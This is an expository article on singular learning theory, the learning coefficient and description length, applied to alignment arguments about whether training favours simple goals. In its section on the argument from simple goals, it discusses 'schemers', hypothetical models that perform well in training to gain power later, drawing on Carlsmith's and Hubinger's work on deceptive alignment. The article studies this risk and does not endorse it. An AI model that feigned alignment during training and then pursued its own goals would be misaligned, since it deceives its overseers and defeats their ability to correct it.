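# Singular learning theory as a measure of simplicity in AI alignment arguments

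## Simplicity in arguments about what training produces

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe has been developing it for more than two decades. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use it to think about which solution a network reaches when its training data allow several.

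Alignment researchers commonly assume that training favours simple solutions, and by "simple" they usually mean "has a short description". A good deal of their reasoning depends on this, including some of the arguments that AI systems will end up with goals nobody chose. Singular learning theory has its own measure of simplicity, which may not agree with description length.

### Weights, loss and the posterior

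A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the adjustable numbers in those steps are its weights. Here w denotes the full list of weights and d the number of weights. Developers choose a loss, which is higher the worse the network does on an example. They then run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. The examples come from the training distribution, the probability distribution over inputs and answers that the developers' data represent.

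For a network that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose the data follow a distribution q and the network's distribution is p. The average loss is then the entropy of q, which no choice of weights can change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Lowering the average loss means lowering this divergence.

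Many weight settings may fit the training data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks with the same training performance can compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Something other than the loss must determine which setting SGD finds, and machine learning researchers call this the inductive bias of training.

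Bayesian statistics handles the choice explicitly. A Bayesian keeps every weight setting, starts from a prior distribution φ(w), and reweights each setting by the probability it gave to the data. After n examples with average loss ℓₙ(w), the posterior probability of a region of weight space is the integral of exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) over that region, divided by the same integral over all weights. A region can therefore have high posterior probability because it fits the data closely or because it is large. SGD does not compute this integral, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights it finds need not lie where the posterior is concentrated. Based on recent experiments, they treat the posterior as a useful guide to training.

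### Short codes and probable hypotheses

Description length is defined in terms of codes. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of four symbols with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and 2⁻¹ + 2⁻² + 2⁻³ + 2⁻³ = 1. By Kraft's theorem, a list of lengths belongs to some prefix code exactly when the sum of 2^(−length) is at most 1, so 2^(−length) behaves like a probability. If messages have probabilities p(x), the code with the shortest average length uses about −log₂ p(x) bits for message x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits used when messages follow a distribution q but are sent with the code built for p.

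Kolmogorov complexity takes the code to be a programming language. Fix a universal machine U, one that can run any program. The definition in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The conditional version K(x | y) gives the program y as a free extra input. Changing the machine changes the numbers, but only so far: for any two universal machines there is a constant c, which does not depend on x, such that the two complexities of x never differ by more than c. This is the invariance theorem, and the constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other.

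The universal prior turns this into a probability. If the machine reads random bits, each program p turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), and m(x) is the total probability of all programs that output x. By the coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, and people usually write the prior as 2^(−K). An object that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less likely. Likewise, a change of machine that adds a constant to K multiplies the probability by a constant.

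Nobody can compute K in general, so statisticians work with description length in an agreed code. A two-part code describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D using H, for a total length of L(H) + L(D | H). A more elaborate hypothesis lengthens the first part but may shorten the second by more.

When the hypothesis is a setting of d weights, the sender has to round them. Suppose the loss rises quadratically as a weight moves away from its best value. An error of size δ then adds a number of bits proportional to nδ² over n examples, so rounding to within about 1/√n adds only a bit or so, and finer rounding isn't worthwhile. Stating one weight to that precision takes about log √n, or (1/2) log n, bits, so all d weights take about (d/2) log n bits. With a million examples, that is about ten bits per weight.

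This parameter-count penalty is standard in statistics, but it depends only on the number of weights, so every setting of the same network gets the same penalty. For the alignment question, this means it cannot rank a network that has learned one goal against the same network with another goal. The quadratic assumption also fits neural networks poorly, because their loss is often flat, or nearly flat, along many directions. A sender could round the weights much more coarsely along those directions.

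### The argument from simple goals

In premises, the alignment argument runs like this:

1. Many different goals would lead a network to perform well in training.
2. Among solutions that perform well, training favours simple ones.
3. Some of these goals are simple and are not what the developers wanted.
4. So training is likely to produce a network with one of those.

The premise that many goals fit is plausible because a system that wants almost anything in the long run, and understands that it is in training, has a reason to behave well until training is over. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemer" for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. His example is a network that developers reward for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to care about gold coins, reward, or something closely correlated with them, while a schemer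 may care about paperclips, staples or happiness.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk published under his forum name, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) gives a detailed version of the simplicity argument. He assumes that the outcome of training depends on the properties of the final algorithm and hardly at all on the route there, and that every candidate model fully understands what the developers want. He then splits a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. All candidates need much the same world model and optimisation procedure, so the difference in complexity has to come from the objective. A model that directly wants what the developers want needs a full specification of it, which may be long, whereas a schemer needs only the simplest long-term objective there is.

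Hubinger also argues by counting. There is roughly one way for a model to want exactly the right thing and a huge number of ways to want something else while going along with training, so he expects a schemer to take fewer bits to specify. He treats comparing the simplest member of each class as a good approximation to comparing whole classes. The coding theorem does not quite justify this, because it applies to different programs that produce the same object, whereas a class of different goals can have far more total probability than its simplest member.

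Critics have challenged the counting step itself. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* targets Carlsmith's counting argument and describes it as resting on the idea that a non-schemer's motives must be benign by definition. Carlsmith assumes less, since his non-schemers can be misaligned in other ways and only need fairly specific goals. But he too doubts the direct step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". That step works if SGD is about equally likely to land on any individual model, and he sees no good reason to assume so. People who assemble car parts usually end up with a car, for example, even though most arrangements of the parts are not cars.

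### Why expect training to favour simplicity?

The reason Carlsmith found most compelling is that a network that uses fewer weights for one job has more left over for others, and will tend to score better. He also cited experiments by Mingard, in which random weight settings of a small network with binary inputs and a single binary output tended to give functions that compress well. He had not looked into these results in depth, but he thought them more substantive than the theorem that often accompanies them, which bounds the probability of a function by 2^(−K) up to a constant. From the summary he had read, that theorem looked close to vacuous, because any distribution over weights yields a code that gives its probable regions short names, so "probable things are simple" would hold for any distribution.

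Hubinger, answering a comment on his talk, offers a broader reason: networks generalise well, and good generalisation comes from simplicity bias. There are theorems showing that if a rule with a short description fits the training data, it will probably also work on new data from the same source. But *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) points out that the proofs use only the fact that short rules are few. Suppose we number all possible rules and allow only those whose number is m^(m^m) for a prime m no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these rules are enormously long, yet one that fits the data comes with the same sort of guarantee. So good generalisation is some evidence that training picks from a small set of solutions, and weaker evidence that the set consists of short programs. Hubinger could fairly reply that such a list would seldom contain a rule that fits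 real data.

If simplicity bias helps because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explains why it helps with beliefs, but not why it would apply to goals. As Carlsmith notes, there are no true goals for the bias to get right, leaving aside some forms of moral realism. The bias might still apply to goals as a side effect.

### Which simplicity?

Carlsmith argues that discussions of this topic are often "problematically vague" about what simplicity is and in what sense SGD selects for it. He separates three meanings. Re-writing simplicity is measured by the length of the code needed to write out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is Hubinger's notion, and it is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity. Parameter simplicity is measured by the number of weights the network itself uses to implement the algorithm. This notion is less precise, but it refers to a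 resource that is actually limited in training, and Carlsmith mostly uses it. Trivial simplicity means high prior probability. In this sense, the premise that training favours simple solutions is true by definition and gives no independent reason to expect one goal over another.

He also avoids assuming what he calls simplicity realism, the view that all these measures track one objective quantity. Without that assumption, anyone who argues from simplicity has to pick a measure and defend the choice.

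How much the choice matters depends on the size of the differences, which Carlsmith estimates to be tiny. Any capable model, scheming or not, will already have concepts such as honesty and reward in its world model. The relevant quantity is the extra information needed to turn one of those concepts into a goal, which in the notation above is something like K(goal | world model). Suppose the world model holds 2⁵⁰ concepts. Fifty bits are enough to give each its own label, so specifying an average concept takes at most 50 bits more than specifying the simplest. If each bit takes one weight, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight network. He offers this as an intuition pump and expects the details to be tricky.

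Fifty bits is a negligible share of the network, but under the prior 2^(−K) it is a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion to one. How much the gap matters therefore depends on how training converts bits into probability, and Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that SGD picks models in proportion to their simplicity. Even a large prior factor need not be decisive. In another of his toy calculations, schemer-like goals outnumber the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining candidates, avoiding a schemer only has to justify 100 extra steps, in a run that may have a million.

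The invariance theorem is little help when two goals differ in complexity by only tens of bits. Suppose goal A is 50 bits simpler than goal B on one machine. Switching machines can shift each goal's complexity by up to a constant c, in opposite directions, so A is guaranteed to remain simpler only if 2c is less than 50. Kolmogorov, in a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, as opposed to tens of thousands. A discrepancy of that size is negligible for a long file, but it could reverse a 50-bit gap. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, notes that for any given string there is some machine on which that string has minimal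 complexity. Someone who chooses the machine after seeing the goals can therefore make either one simpler.

None of this shows that the order flips between sensible languages, since switching languages may well affect both goals in the same way. But an argument that rests on a few dozen bits needs a reason to prefer one language, and the fact that switching only adds a constant doesn't provide one.

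Carlsmith grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, though perhaps only very slightly simpler ones. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. He gives simplicity little independent weight in this estimate, and he thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer must do probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He also distrusts the simplicity argument's predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, strong selection for simplicity would produce hydrogen-maximisers even from training focused entirely on gold coins.

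### Counting weights instead of code

The length of a function's shortest program ignores how many other programs compute it. The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function should count as simpler if many programs compute it, so that two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program. The universal prior already adds up programs in this way. Commenters on the post pointed out that, for programs, this changes a function's complexity by at most a constant. A constant of ten bits would still allow a factor of about a thousand in the function's probability. Neural networks have similar redundancy, since a great many weight settings can compute the same function.

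Singular learning theory measures the simplicity of a solution by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is almost as low. A solution that tolerates large changes to its weights occupies more volume than one that needs many weights at exact values, and the Bayesian posterior favours it accordingly. The theory's measure of complexity, the learning coefficient, is how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss shrinks. Unlike description length, it can be defined without choosing a programming language, although it depends on the network's architecture and the data. Perhaps alignment arguments should use this measure in place of description length. But each may capture something the other misses, or SGD, which is not a Bayesian sampler, may follow neither closely enough to support conclusions about goals.

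## The free energy formula and the learning coefficient

Watanabe proved a formula that generalizes the parameter-count penalty of (d/2) log n. In it the learning coefficient, λ, takes the place of d/2. It depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum, so it can differ between two solutions that the same network might reach. (Logarithms here are natural except where bits are mentioned.)

### Regular and singular models

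The theorem concerns n independent examples from a distribution q, a model p(x|w) with d weights, and a prior φ(w). The expected loss on a new example is ℓ(w), the average loss on the n training examples is ℓₙ(w), and w₀ is a weight setting that minimizes expected loss. The excess loss is D(w) = ℓ(w) − ℓ(w₀). If some weight setting reproduces q exactly, statisticians call q realizable, and D(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to q.

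*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. This matrix describes how quickly the model's predictions change as the weights move. In the realizable case it equals the matrix of second derivatives of D at w₀, so positive definiteness means that D rises quadratically in every direction from w₀.

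Neural networks are singular because different weights can produce the same function. Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Watanabe also lists mixture models, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as singular, and remarks that a model designed to extract hidden structure from data naturally becomes singular.

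### How fast the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of all the weights whose excess loss is at most ε. If D is an analytic function (one that equals its own power series near each point) and the prior is smooth and positive, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) therefore describes λ informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

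Four examples, each with two weights, show what the two numbers mean. Both weights have a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, so the possible pairs of weights fill a square of area 4.

| Excess loss | Weights within ε | Their area | λ | m | Share of the square at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁² | a strip | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w₁²w₂² | a cross | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
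| w₁⁴ | a wider strip | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |

Each of these is, up to a constant factor, the loss of a very small network. Suppose the loss is squared error and the targets are pure noise, so the best output is always zero. A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two uncorrelated inputs has the first loss. Both weights must be close to zero, and the good settings form a disc of radius √ε.

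If the network computes w₁x and never uses its second weight, the loss is w₁². The second weight can take any value, so the settings with loss below ε fill a strip of width 2√ε.

A network with its two weights in series computes w₁w₂x. If either weight is zero, the output is zero whatever the other weight is, so the best settings form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the region around each line looks like the strip and has the same exponent, 1/2. Near the crossing, more settings are close to optimal because both weights can be moderately small at once, which produces the logarithm and raises m to 2.

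Finally, a network that uses one weight twice computes w₁²x, with loss w₁⁴. Near zero, this loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, so it stays below ε as long as |w₁| is below ε^(1/4).

For products of powers like the last three, λ is the smallest value of 1/kᵢ, where kᵢ is the exponent of the i-th weight, and m is the number of weights that attain this minimum. Pepin Lehalleur (2024) sets this rule as an exercise in *Singular learning theory*.

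In a regular model, the excess loss near w₀ is approximately a sum of d squared terms with positive coefficients. The weights with excess loss below ε form an ellipsoid whose axes all scale as √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the loss rises quadratically in r directions and is completely flat in the rest, the same calculation gives λ = r/2. People therefore often interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters, although the w₁⁴ example shows it need not be a whole number.

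When the prior is positive at an optimum in the interior of the weight space, λ cannot exceed d/2. An analytic loss rises at most quadratically from its minimum, so the set of weights with loss within ε of the minimum always contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε, and degeneracy can only make that set larger.

### What resolution of singularities contributes

Most losses are not products of powers, and the set of best weights may have crossings and cusps where no quadratic approximation works. Resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees that one can still describe the weights in new coordinates, patch by patch, so that in each patch the loss is a product of powers times a factor that is never zero.

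In the disc example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²), where only u² can vanish. The substitution also scales areas by a factor |u|, called the Jacobian, which the volume calculation must include. In general, if a coordinate u appears in the loss as u^(2k) and in the Jacobian as |u|^h, then the volume where u^(2k) is at most ε scales as ε^((h+1)/(2k)). For the disc, k = 1 and h = 1, which gives the exponent 1 again. The learning coefficient is the smallest such exponent over all coordinates and patches, since the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that share this exponent in one patch.

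Watanabe's 2012 paper has an example with three weights, taken from a small neural network, whose loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one coordinate patch, substituting c = ab(bt − 1), where t is a new coordinate, gives ab + c = ab²t. The loss becomes a²b⁴(t² + 1), and the Jacobian is |ab²|. The exponent from a is (1+1)/2 = 1, and the exponent from b is (2+1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4 with m = 1. A regular model with three weights would have λ = 3/2.

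The new coordinates also solve a problem with noise, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, treats as the second main difficulty of singular models. Training data show only ℓₙ, whose excess differs from D by a random amount:

ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(w₀) = D(w) − √(D(w)/n) ξₙ(w).

Away from the best weights, ξₙ behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean zero. At the best weights it takes the form 0/0, and its value may depend on the direction of approach. √D is a product of powers of the new coordinates and divides the numerator exactly, so in these coordinates ξₙ is well defined everywhere and converges to a Gaussian process as n grows.

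Multiplying the equation by n turns the noise term into √(nD) ξₙ. The weights that still matter after n examples are those with nD of order one or less. For these weights the noise term is also of order one, however large n is. Sampling noise can therefore change the constant term of the formula but not the coefficient of log n.

### From volume to free energy

The free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

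Ignore the noise for a moment. Relative to the best weights, the integral discounts a setting with excess loss t by exp(−nt). That factor is close to 1 when t is much smaller than 1/n and negligible when t is much larger, so the integral is roughly exp(−nℓₙ(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n). By the volume law, V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

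Fₙ = nℓₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The last term stays bounded in probability as n grows. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is only about 2.6, so changing λ by one affects the free energy much more than changing m by one.

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty reduces to (d/2) log n and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, interprets this penalty in terms of the posterior, which concentrates in a ball of radius about 1/√n. The sender of a two-part code would round the weights to the same precision.

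*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule that the free energy Fₙ exactly equals the total training loss averaged over the posterior plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The average loss exceeds nℓₙ(w₀) by only a bounded amount, so nearly all of λ log n comes from the divergence, which measures how far the data have narrowed down the weights.

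The proof requires that the examples be independent draws from q, that the weights lie in a closed and bounded set, and that the logarithm of the ratio between the best distribution and p(x|w) be analytic in w. All the best weight settings must give the same distribution. The log ratio must also have relatively finite variance, meaning that the average of its square is at most a constant times D(w). Without this condition, the division that makes ξₙ well behaved can fail. Realizable and regular cases satisfy it automatically. Watanabe warns that it does not hold in general when a model is singular and cannot reproduce q, which matters for networks trained on real data.

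### Two regions competing for the posterior

The λ discussed so far describes the whole weight space, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) is more useful for alignment. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by applying the volume law to a small ball around one local minimum w\*. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best weights. Restricting the free energy integral to the ball gives the same expansion, with the loss, λ and m of that local minimum. Lau and colleagues assume that no equally good point in the ball is more degenerate than w\*, and that the relatively finite variance condition holds inside the ball.

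A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its local free energy. If two regions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ therefore grow as n raised to the difference in λ. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly treats λ as determining which of several equally good algorithms the posterior favours. Under the prior 2^(−K), the 50-bit difference between goals in Carlsmith's example gives fixed odds of about 10¹⁵. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 5 in λ gives the same odds with a thousand examples, but 10³⁰ with a million.

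If the losses differ, the region with less volume may win in the end. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher per example than region B, but λ = 5 where B has λ = 50, and ignore multiplicities and constant terms. Then

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 45 log n.

A holds more of the posterior while 0.01n − 45 log n is negative. With 10,000 examples, A's higher loss raises its free energy by 100 relative to B's, and its lower λ reduces it by about 414, so the odds in favour of A are more than 10¹³⁶ to one. The two terms are equal at n of about 48,600. Above that, B holds more of the posterior, and with 100,000 examples the odds in favour of B are more than 10²⁰⁹ to one.

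The crossover point depends heavily on the difference in loss. If A's loss were only 0.0001 higher, the crossover would come at about 7.1 million examples. The example also assumes that the gap in training loss is exactly 0.01. In a real sample, the total gap fluctuates by an amount that grows like √n, so the crossover comes somewhat earlier in some samples and later in others.

So the posterior may stay concentrated for a long time on a solution that fits worse. Lau and colleagues likewise conclude from the local formula that Bayesian inference over weights is not a search for the lowest loss. More data can shift the posterior from a degenerate solution to a more accurate one, but once n has passed the crossover, more data never shifts it back to the degenerate one.

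The example assumes more than the theorem guarantees. Since λ is at most d/2, a network in which B has λ = 50 has at least 100 weights, so A, with λ = 5, must be singular. A also cannot represent the true distribution, because B fits better. Relatively finite variance may fail in this case, so the example has to assume that it holds within A, even if the network as a whole can represent the true distribution.

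### Generalization error

The learning coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian predicts new examples. The prediction is an average over all weight settings, weighted by the posterior. Let Gₙ be the expected loss of that averaged prediction on a new example from q. Watanabe's 2022 review gives its mean over training sets as

E[Gₙ] = ℓ(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n).

In the realizable case, λ/n is therefore the leading term in the average divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, this term is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a regular model with 1,000 weights. The multiplicity m appears only in the next term, −(m − 1)/(n log n), according to *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025).

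An exact identity, E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ], connects the two uses of λ. Adding one example raises λ log n by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. (This is not quite a proof, because bounded terms in the free energy could change by more than 1/n at a single step. Watanabe derives the generalization formula separately.) Since F₀ = 0, the identity also means that the expected free energy is the sum of the expected losses from predicting each example after seeing only the ones before it.

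This explains why the posterior can favour region A even when region B generalizes better. Suppose one Bayesian uses only the weights in A and another only those in B. By the formula, their expected losses, measured from B's best loss, are 0.01 + 5/n and 50/n, so B predicts better once n exceeds 4,500. Yet A keeps most of the posterior until about 48,600 examples, because the free energy also includes B's higher early losses. Watanabe notes more generally that the model and prior with the lowest free energy are not the ones with the lowest generalization loss.

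A lower λ therefore means better generalization only between solutions with equal expected loss, where λ/n is the only leading-order difference. Levine's account of the posterior concentrating on the best-generalizing solutions is about this case, since all the candidates fit the truth exactly.

The generalization formula needs the same conditions as the free energy formula, and it also requires averaging over the posterior, so it does not cover a network that uses a single weight setting. For the setting that fits the training data best, Watanabe finds a different excess loss, which depends on the largest value the random term ξₙ takes on the set of best weights. This is a reason to prefer the Bayesian average in singular models. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link between λ and generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting, and Levine calls it a central open question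 whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The formula also requires new examples to come from q, so it gives no guarantee about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### What the constant term leaves out of view

For a regular model one can write the constant out. Apart from a random part, it is

−log φ(w₀) + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at w₀. So it contains both the prior density at the solution and the ordinary curvature of the loss. Two quadratic basins of very different widths have the same λ and differ only here. In a singular model the constant is harder to write down. It depends on the resolution and on the random process ξₙ, and it does not settle to a fixed number as the data grow.

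A prior that is positive at the best weights cannot change λ. If it made region B less probable by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, the crossover with A would move from about 48,600 examples to about 59,500. If someone built a preference for short descriptions into the prior over weights, it would also act as a fixed penalty, which any difference in λ would outweigh with enough examples.

The advantage of degenerate solutions depends on a prior that allows them. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so it is zero at the degenerate weights, where that matrix is not invertible. Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models, which removes the advantage.

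One benefit of leaving out the constant is that λ doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the weights. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Near a solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive bounds, so it affects c and the volume at any particular ε, but not the exponent. The invariance theorem gives a similar guarantee for Kolmogorov complexity, and in both cases one still has to ask whether the constant is small enough to ignore.

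In a large network, the curvature term may not be negligible. Suppose two solutions both have a million directions in which the loss rises quadratically, but one is a hundred times more sharply curved in each direction. The curvature term then differs by ½ log 100, or about 2.3, per direction, and by 2.3 million in total. With a million training examples, λ would have to differ by about 167,000 to offset that. The λ log n term dominates as n goes to infinity, but a fixed network with a finite training set can be far from that limit.

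## Theorems relating the learning coefficient to description length

A code can name a region holding a share V of the prior in about −log₂ V bits, so the volume law is already close to a statement about description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turned this law into a theorem about two-part codes. The link between λ and the length of the shortest program is much less settled, with only upper bounds and conjectures so far.

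### A code built from volumes

Suppose a sender uses a two-part code to transmit n examples from q to a receiver who has the network's architecture but not its weights. The first part names a distribution p, and the second is the data in the code built for p. The redundancy is the total length minus the length the data would have in the code built for q itself:

Rₙ = L(p) + Σ log( q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ) ).

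A network can represent a continuum of distributions, and no code has names for all of them. Sender and receiver therefore agree on a finite grid, chosen so that every distribution in the model has a divergence of at most ε from some grid point. The name of a grid point p\* has length

L(p\*) = log( Vol(W) / V(p\*, ε) ),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space and V(p\*, ε) is the volume of the weights whose distribution is within ε of p\*. If one weight setting in 1,024 gives a distribution that close to p\*, the name of p\* has ten bits. In this code, the hypotheses with short names are the ones that the architecture produces from many different weights.

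Urdshals and colleagues prove that for any q the model can reproduce exactly, and any independent sample from it, the redundancy is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula has the leading term λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of examples. With λ = 50 and a million examples, this term is about 1,000 bits, compared with about 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 weights.

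In the proof, the sender uses the grid point nearest to the distribution that fits the data best. Even that distribution has a divergence from q of about 1/n, so a grid much finer than this makes the names longer without shortening the encoded data. A grid g times coarser shortens the name by only about λ log g, while the excess length of the encoded data grows in proportion to g. The best tolerance is therefore proportional to 1/n. At that tolerance, the encoded data are only a bounded amount longer than they would be in the code for q. Nearly all the redundancy comes from the name, whose length is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n by the volume law.

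The volume law describes the region around q, however, whereas the name depends on the region around a grid point that varies with the sample. To connect the two, Urdshals and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that every distribution in the model gives each of them at least some fixed positive probability. The divergence then behaves like a squared distance, and the two volumes differ by at most a constant factor. (The regions around neighbouring grid points also overlap, so their shares of the volume may add up to more than 1, which would violate Kraft's theorem. If no weight setting lies in more than 100 regions, making every name seven bits longer solves this.)

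The independence assumption fits language models poorly because the words in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each chunk of text as a single example, which is reasonable for pretraining, the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They say their framework does not yet explain what a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Arguments about goals often concern those later phases.

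The theorem shows that a code with this redundancy exists, but other codes can do better on particular distributions. If sender and receiver agree in advance on a one-bit name for a single distribution, encoding data from it takes one extra bit, however large n is. A code based on programs gives a short name to every distribution with a short program, so its redundancy on data from those distributions doesn't grow with n.

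### Bits per weight and bits per halving

People who compress networks often want to know how many bits to keep for each weight. Urdshals and colleagues give what they call a less formal argument for this. If every weight lies on a grid with spacing h, a grid cell in d dimensions has volume of about h^d. They set this equal to the volume of the weight settings near w\* with excess loss of at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, h^d = ε^λ, where λ is now the local learning coefficient at w\*. Since the number of grid values for each weight is proportional to 1/h, the number of bits per weight is about

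(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For a model with a million weights, λ = 50,000 and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives half a bit per weight, compared with about five bits per weight for a regular model of the same size.

A cell with the right volume may still have the wrong shape. For the two-weight loss w₁² from the earlier table, with a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives a grid spacing of about 0.1. Rounding to that grid can move w₁ by 0.05, which raises the loss to 0.0025, 25 times the tolerance. The cell is too wide along w₁ and much narrower than it needs to be along w₂. A code that uses all its bits on w₁ achieves the total in the formula. So λ/d is best understood as an average for codes that adapt to the shape of the region, and rounding every weight equally may take more bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested equal rounding on the Pythia language models and found that checkpoints with higher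 estimated λ generally needed finer grids.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who led that project, had made a related argument in February 2025, in a comment on Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025), a forum post about singular learning theory and programs. Start from a weight setting w_ε whose loss is within ε of a local minimum. By the volume law, the settings within ε/2 fill a share of about 2^(−λ) of the region within ε, so it takes about λ bits to say which part of the region they occupy. Reaching a smaller tolerance η takes log₂(ε/η) such halvings. Ignoring the multiplicity, this suggests

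K(w_η | w_ε) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η).

With λ = 50, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes about ten halvings, or 500 bits. The argument does not include the bits needed to specify w_ε. The constant c in the volume law cancels because it affects both volumes equally.

The inequality can be far from tight. A receiver who can compute the loss could search the neighbourhood of w_ε for a better setting, using only a short search program and the value of η. So if the data distribution has a short program, describing a very accurate weight setting may take far fewer than λ log₂(ε/η) bits.

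### Bushnaq's error bound

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction that starts from the universal prior over programs. If a program μ generates the data, its total expected excess loss over any number of examples is at most about K(μ) bits. Lucius Bushnaq has been trying to show that Bayesian learning on certain neural networks is a computable version of Solomonoff induction. He marked his February sketch as superseded, with a note that *Proof idea* "contains many mistakes". The finished version is *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), where AIT stands for algorithmic information theory, the theory of program length.

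A uniform prior over programs can favor functions that have short programs. If all strings of T bits are equally likely as programs, and the machine ignores any bits that a function doesn't need, then a function with a C-bit program gets a 2^(−C) share of the prior probability, much as it does under the universal prior. Bushnaq also limits the machine's running time and memory, which makes the method computable. Its total prediction loss then exceeds that of any program μ\* within those limits by at most the length of μ\* in bits.

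For a neural network, he replaces programs with weight settings and uses a uniform prior over a cube of weights. Let w\* be any weight setting in the cube. For a tolerance ε, consider the weights whose log-probabilities (in base 2) differ from those of w\* by at most ε for every possible input and label. If these weights fill a share S of the cube, let C(w\*, ε) = −log₂ S. Then after n examples,

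(total loss of the Bayesian learner) ≤ (total loss of w\*) + C(w\*, ε) + nε,

with expected losses in bits. If C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001, then over 100,000 examples the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w\*, or about 0.011 bits per example.

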